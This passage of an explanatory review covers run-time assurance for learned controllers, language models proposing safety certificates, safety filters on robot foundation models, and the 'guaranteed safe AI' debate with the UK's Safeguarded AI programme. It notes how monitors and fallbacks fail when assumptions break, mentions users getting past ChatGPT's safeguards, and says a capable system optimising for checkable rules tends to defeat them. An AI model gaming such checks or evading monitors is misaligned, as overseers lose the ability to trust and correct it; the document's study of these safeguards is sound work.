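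F3269 is an industry standard, though, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. According to its 2021 text, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. A specialist from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed one of its examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional recovery function and the pilot as a second fallback. The example doesn't mean the FAA has approved such an autopilot.

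The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in operation, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. It doesn't set certification requirements. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues write that complexity and continued learning make neural controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the existing criteria for US military aircraft. They propose a structured safety argument for a neural controller with a safety filter.

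European guidance is more detailed but unfinished. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning, as well as operations in which the human is remote or absent. The paper is exploratory and was open for comments until August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

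EASA (2026) also told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of a machine-learning model can't be separated from its data and learning process. It expects evidence that the data are representative and that the model handles new inputs. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much the aircraft relies on the AI. A good fallback might reduce that amount, but nothing in this approach suggests it would eliminate the need for evidence.

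Boeing and EASA have been working on such requirements with an aircraft. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations of machine-learning taxiing and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan. Cofer recommends starting with uses where a failure matters little, or with small networks that have a few numerical inputs, and leaving camera-based functions that need the highest assurance for later.

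### Can a verified fallback replace a verified network?

The certification argument for run-time assurance is that engineers don't have to verify the network if the monitor always switches to the fallback in time and the fallback can always recover. Desai and colleagues proved this for SOTER. ASTM also cites an economic benefit, since the developer can update the network after certification with little or no new approval work.

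The logic is sound, but whether its premises hold on a real aircraft is harder to establish.

One difficulty in the taxiing system is that the network and the vision monitor use the same camera, so dirt on the lens can mislead both. GPS and inertial measurements are not fully independent checks, because the vision monitor's estimate can reset the GPS position, and either estimate can be the starting point for the inertial one. A vision error of 2 metres could therefore end up in all three estimates, which would then agree with one another and be wrong. The inertial monitor also drifts. If it misreads acceleration by 0.02 m/s², its position is off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 4 metres after 20.

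F3269 requires the input manager to check all data for consistency, and the recovery function may use only data that have passed. This catches sudden jumps and impossible values. A constant error, like that of the trolley sensor that always read 3 too low, can still pass. Auto GCAS is similarly vulnerable to errors in its terrain database. If the database lists a ridge as 50 metres lower than it is, the system may pull up too late, even if the recovery manoeuvre works well.

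Timing is just as important, as the crashes of SOTER's drone showed. The diving jet in the example above loses 141 metres of height every second, so it drops 28 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. F3269 requires the designer to account for the whole sequence, from the sensor reading through detection and switching to the end of the recovery. If the network and the monitor share a processor, the designer must also show that a busy network can't delay the monitor.

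Frequent takeovers are a more basic problem, because they make the learned controller's quality matter again. If takeovers happen λ times per hour, and the fallback fails in a fraction q of them, the accident rate is

λ · q

Auto GCAS rarely has to take over, so a bound of 0.18% on q is reassuring. SOTER's drone needed about one takeover per hour. An aircraft with that takeover rate and q = 0.18% would crash about once every 560 hours. To meet the limit of one failure per billion hours, its fallback could fail at most once in a billion takeovers. If the fallback had to take over only once in 1,000 hours, it could fail once in a million takeovers and still meet the limit.

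Tests alone can't demonstrate even the second figure, because that would take about three million recoveries without a failure. The fallback therefore needs a proof, and q then depends mostly on how often the proof's assumptions fail. The assumptions may well fail at the same time as a takeover occurs, since a storm that causes the network to make errors can also produce gusts beyond the assumed limit.

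The takeover rate is much easier to measure. About 3,000 hours without a takeover would support a rate below one in 1,000 hours, provided that the conditions were representative and the network didn't change. An update to the network can raise the rate, so ASTM's promise of easy updates holds only if someone measures the rate again. F3269 tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, and Hobbs and colleagues also say that it doesn't replace confidence in the main controller. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a reasonable compromise from earlier work by Hook and colleagues, which gives the developer partial credit for whatever evidence exists about the unassured function.

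## Do the methods extend to foundation models?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data so that people can use it for many tasks. The best-known kind is the language model, which writes text and program code. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and outputs movements for a robot.

Engineers can design a safe system by having a foundation model propose controllers, invariants or certificates that a sound checker accepts or rejects. The methods apply almost unchanged to this use. Engineers can also make the model the advanced controller, which operates the machine directly. The methods then apply only as far as someone can define a violation and measure how close the machine is to one.

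### A language model as the learner

The learner in CEGIS has usually been a solver or a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers in a template that someone chose in advance. A language model can propose a whole formula instead. In *BarrierBench* (2025), language-model agents propose a barrier certificate together with a controller, and an SMT solver checks both. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write certificates, so nobody has to choose the degree of a polynomial first.

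The October 2026 paper *LLM2Cert* compares this approach with older ones. Its language model receives the plant's equations, the initial and unsafe states and the limits on the control actions, and has up to five attempts. One of its plants is

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁ and dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂

The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Both control actions must lie between −1 and 1. Apart from a change of sign, the model proposed

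B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, with u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

The proposed invariant is therefore the disc of radius 1 around the origin. SMT solvers confirmed that the actions stay within their limits and that the disc contains every initial state and no unsafe one. Within 30 seconds, they could not prove or refute the remaining condition, that the plant never leaves the disc. A language-model agent then proved it in Lean on its third attempt. The short proof shows that at the edge of the disc, the plant's own motion raises B at a rate of at most 0.7, while the controller lowers it at a rate of at least 1, so B falls.

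LLM2Cert proved certificates for 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. Five older methods were together applicable to 51 of the systems and solved 19 of them by their own standards. Only 11 of those 19 certificates passed a strict check that allowed no numerical tolerances or other relaxations. LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 under the strict standard.

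The comparison may overstate the language model's ability, because 80 of the 105 systems come from published papers and the model may have seen similar certificates in training. It solved 66 of those 80 but only 8 of the 14 systems built for the benchmark, though these also have more variables. The controllers it proposes are short formulas for plants with known equations. The results show a better way to search for proofs, but they don't help verify a large network.

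### Unreliable proposals and unreliable specifications

An unreliable language model, like Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's unproved demonstrator, can make the search fail but can't weaken the proof, because the checker never relies on the model. The same applies when the model writes the proof itself. LLM2Cert fixes the theorem in advance, lets the agent write only the proof, and rejects any proof with a gap or an extra axiom.

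A specification or environment model that the language model writes is much more dangerous. Suppose the language model reads the trolley's documentation and writes |d| ≤ 0.1 instead of |d| ≤ 1. The controller u = −0.03x then passes the check, since 0.97 · 4 + 0.1 = 3.98. The proof is correct, but a real gust of 1 moves the trolley from 4 to 4.88. The checker can't catch this mistake because it takes the limit on the gusts as given.

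In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues therefore want engineers to treat generated specifications as hypotheses and to check that each one is consistent, that a system can satisfy it, that it traces back to a written requirement and that it fits observed behaviour. Records of real gusts would expose the trolley's false limit. But these checks are unlikely to reveal a requirement that everyone forgot to write down.

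### An architecture for models in control

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues also propose an architecture for machines that contain foundation models. It is a research agenda, not a tested system, and it has three main parts:

- **Symbolic interfaces.** The model turns sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties. It must be able to report "unknown".
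- **Contracts.** Each component comes with a list of assumptions, such as lighting and response time, and a list of what it should deliver under them, such as a maximum position error.
- **A Simplex layer.** The learned controller serves as the advanced controller.

This lets engineers verify the parts around the model without verifying the model itself. The interface is the weak point because if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the description shows an empty road and every later proof applies only to an empty road. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description. They rely partly on the Simplex layer to handle these errors, but the safe controller also needs input showing that the pedestrian is there.

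### Filters on robot foundation models

Experiments so far cover only something like the bottom layer of this architecture. Several groups have put a safety filter on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm.

*VLSA* (2025) introduced a filter and a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated arm does 16 tasks with obstacles near the target or in the way. A separate vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, and depth cameras measure its shape. The program encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses a control-barrier filter to keep the two apart. Across 1,600 runs, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target.

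*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. It maps all occupied space with depth sensors and computes a control barrier function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. Wilkinson and colleagues ran the VLPSA and VLSA filters under the same conditions, and specified the relevant obstacle for the VLSA filter.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
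|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With the *VLSA* filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, ignoring held objects | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| With their full filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The full filter allowed a third as many collisions as the VLSA filter, but the arm completed about the same share of tasks safely. On tasks where the target object varied, completion fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0%. After the filter pushes the arm off its path, the model may keep directing the arm toward an object that the filter prevents it from touching. *VLSA* describes a related problem, in which the filtered arm reaches heights that were rare in the model's training data and then behaves erratically.

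In theory, neither filter should allow collisions with the parts it protects. The theorems are sound, but their assumptions failed, as they did in SOTER's crashes. Wilkinson and colleagues trace their remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper and a quirk of the simulator. The VLSA filter sometimes picked the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size. To remove noise, it discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre, and some of those may belong to the obstacle. The filters protect well against the robot model's mistakes but not against errors in perception.

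Other filters depend even more on learned perception. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter that takes the safety rule in words. The filter worked better when given the obstacles' true positions than when given camera images. With images, collision rates stayed high on two tasks. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the robot model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of its input it draws on, so it may miss whatever the model misses.

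Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter on a real arm. They had trained the arm's model on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which included obstacles. The filter ran 150 times a second. In one continuous trial, the arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the safety function stayed positive throughout. The trial does not establish how often the filter fails. A fast enough obstacle could still hit the arm, because the map updates with a delay and the arm's speed is limited.

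### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply the same kind of reasoning to advanced AI in general. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence, and point out that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their alternative rests on four premises:

1. Someone can build a world model that covers every effect of the AI's outputs that matters for safety. Where effects are uncertain, the model should err on the side of caution.
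2. Someone can write a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier can prove that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, or can at least put a sound limit on the probability of a violation.
4. A monitor can detect when the world stops matching the model, and a backup system can then keep at least a smaller set of safety requirements.

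If all four hold, nobody has to understand how the AI works. But a strong verifier can't make up for a poor world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof for n steps supports only a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, that is about 37% after 10,000 steps.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough even if they had one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the necessary biology alone would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

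Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as reality stays within its limits. The trolley's |d| ≤ 1 is such a model, since it bounds d without describing how wind works. Ammann's example is showing that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it through the membrane of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests avoiding the biology altogether by restricting DNA synthesis machines to a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board.

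Omohundro's version seems feasible because the program only has to compare sequences. Ammann's is much harder, and in a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea of finding limits that are both true and useful "risible". For human behaviour, at least, the critics seem to be right so far. A model that allows people to react in any way is sound, but almost no advice could be proved safe in it.

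Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be dangerous if it can plan reliably, in which case an accurate enough world model must be possible. But engineers cannot inspect a model inside an AI and use it in a proof. Their better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them visible.

Hatfield-Dodds also says that a real guarantee would make run-time monitoring pointless. This objection is weaker, because a monitor can check whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

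### Collisions and misleading answers

The specification is the harder premise for a language model that talks to people.

| Requirement | What a checker has to know | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The robot arm hits nothing | Where the arm and the obstacles are | Stopping, unless something is moving toward the arm |
| The DNA machine makes only approved sequences | The approved list | Refusing the order |
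| The assistant does not mislead the user | What the user believes and will conclude | None that always works |

A collision limit is a condition on distance, which sensors can measure before anything goes wrong. Whether a response breaks the rule "Do not mislead the user" depends on more than its text. A true sentence can mislead someone who lacks the context, and an obvious joke may be false but harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar rule, that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They note that harm is vague and depends on many facts about the world, and that forbidding advice the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

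A designer can replace the rule with one that a program can check, such as "every figure in the answer must appear in the cited document". An answer can satisfy this rule and still mislead by leaving out an important figure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them.

Finding a safe fallback is also a problem. An assistant can decline to answer, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may take them anyway. A backup controller can't withdraw a misleading answer after the user has read it.

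Ammann replies that designers don't have to define harm in general, only which states to avoid in a particular application. With a design like Black-Box Simplex, they can also check whether the system can still recover instead of whether each action is safe. This is easier to verify, but recovering still means avoiding unsafe states, so someone has to define those first. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software.

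This concession narrows the disagreement a good deal. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about a general assistant's advice.

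### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas with £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it. It was meant to show that AI could run physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

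In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the strand of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have developed specialised AI, because general models were likely to gain the same abilities soon anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that strand to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications, although existing projects could finish, and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

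According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. As a precedent, Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. That work took a great deal of human labour, which language models might now reduce. As they do, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to check. Safeguarded AI still lists physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027.
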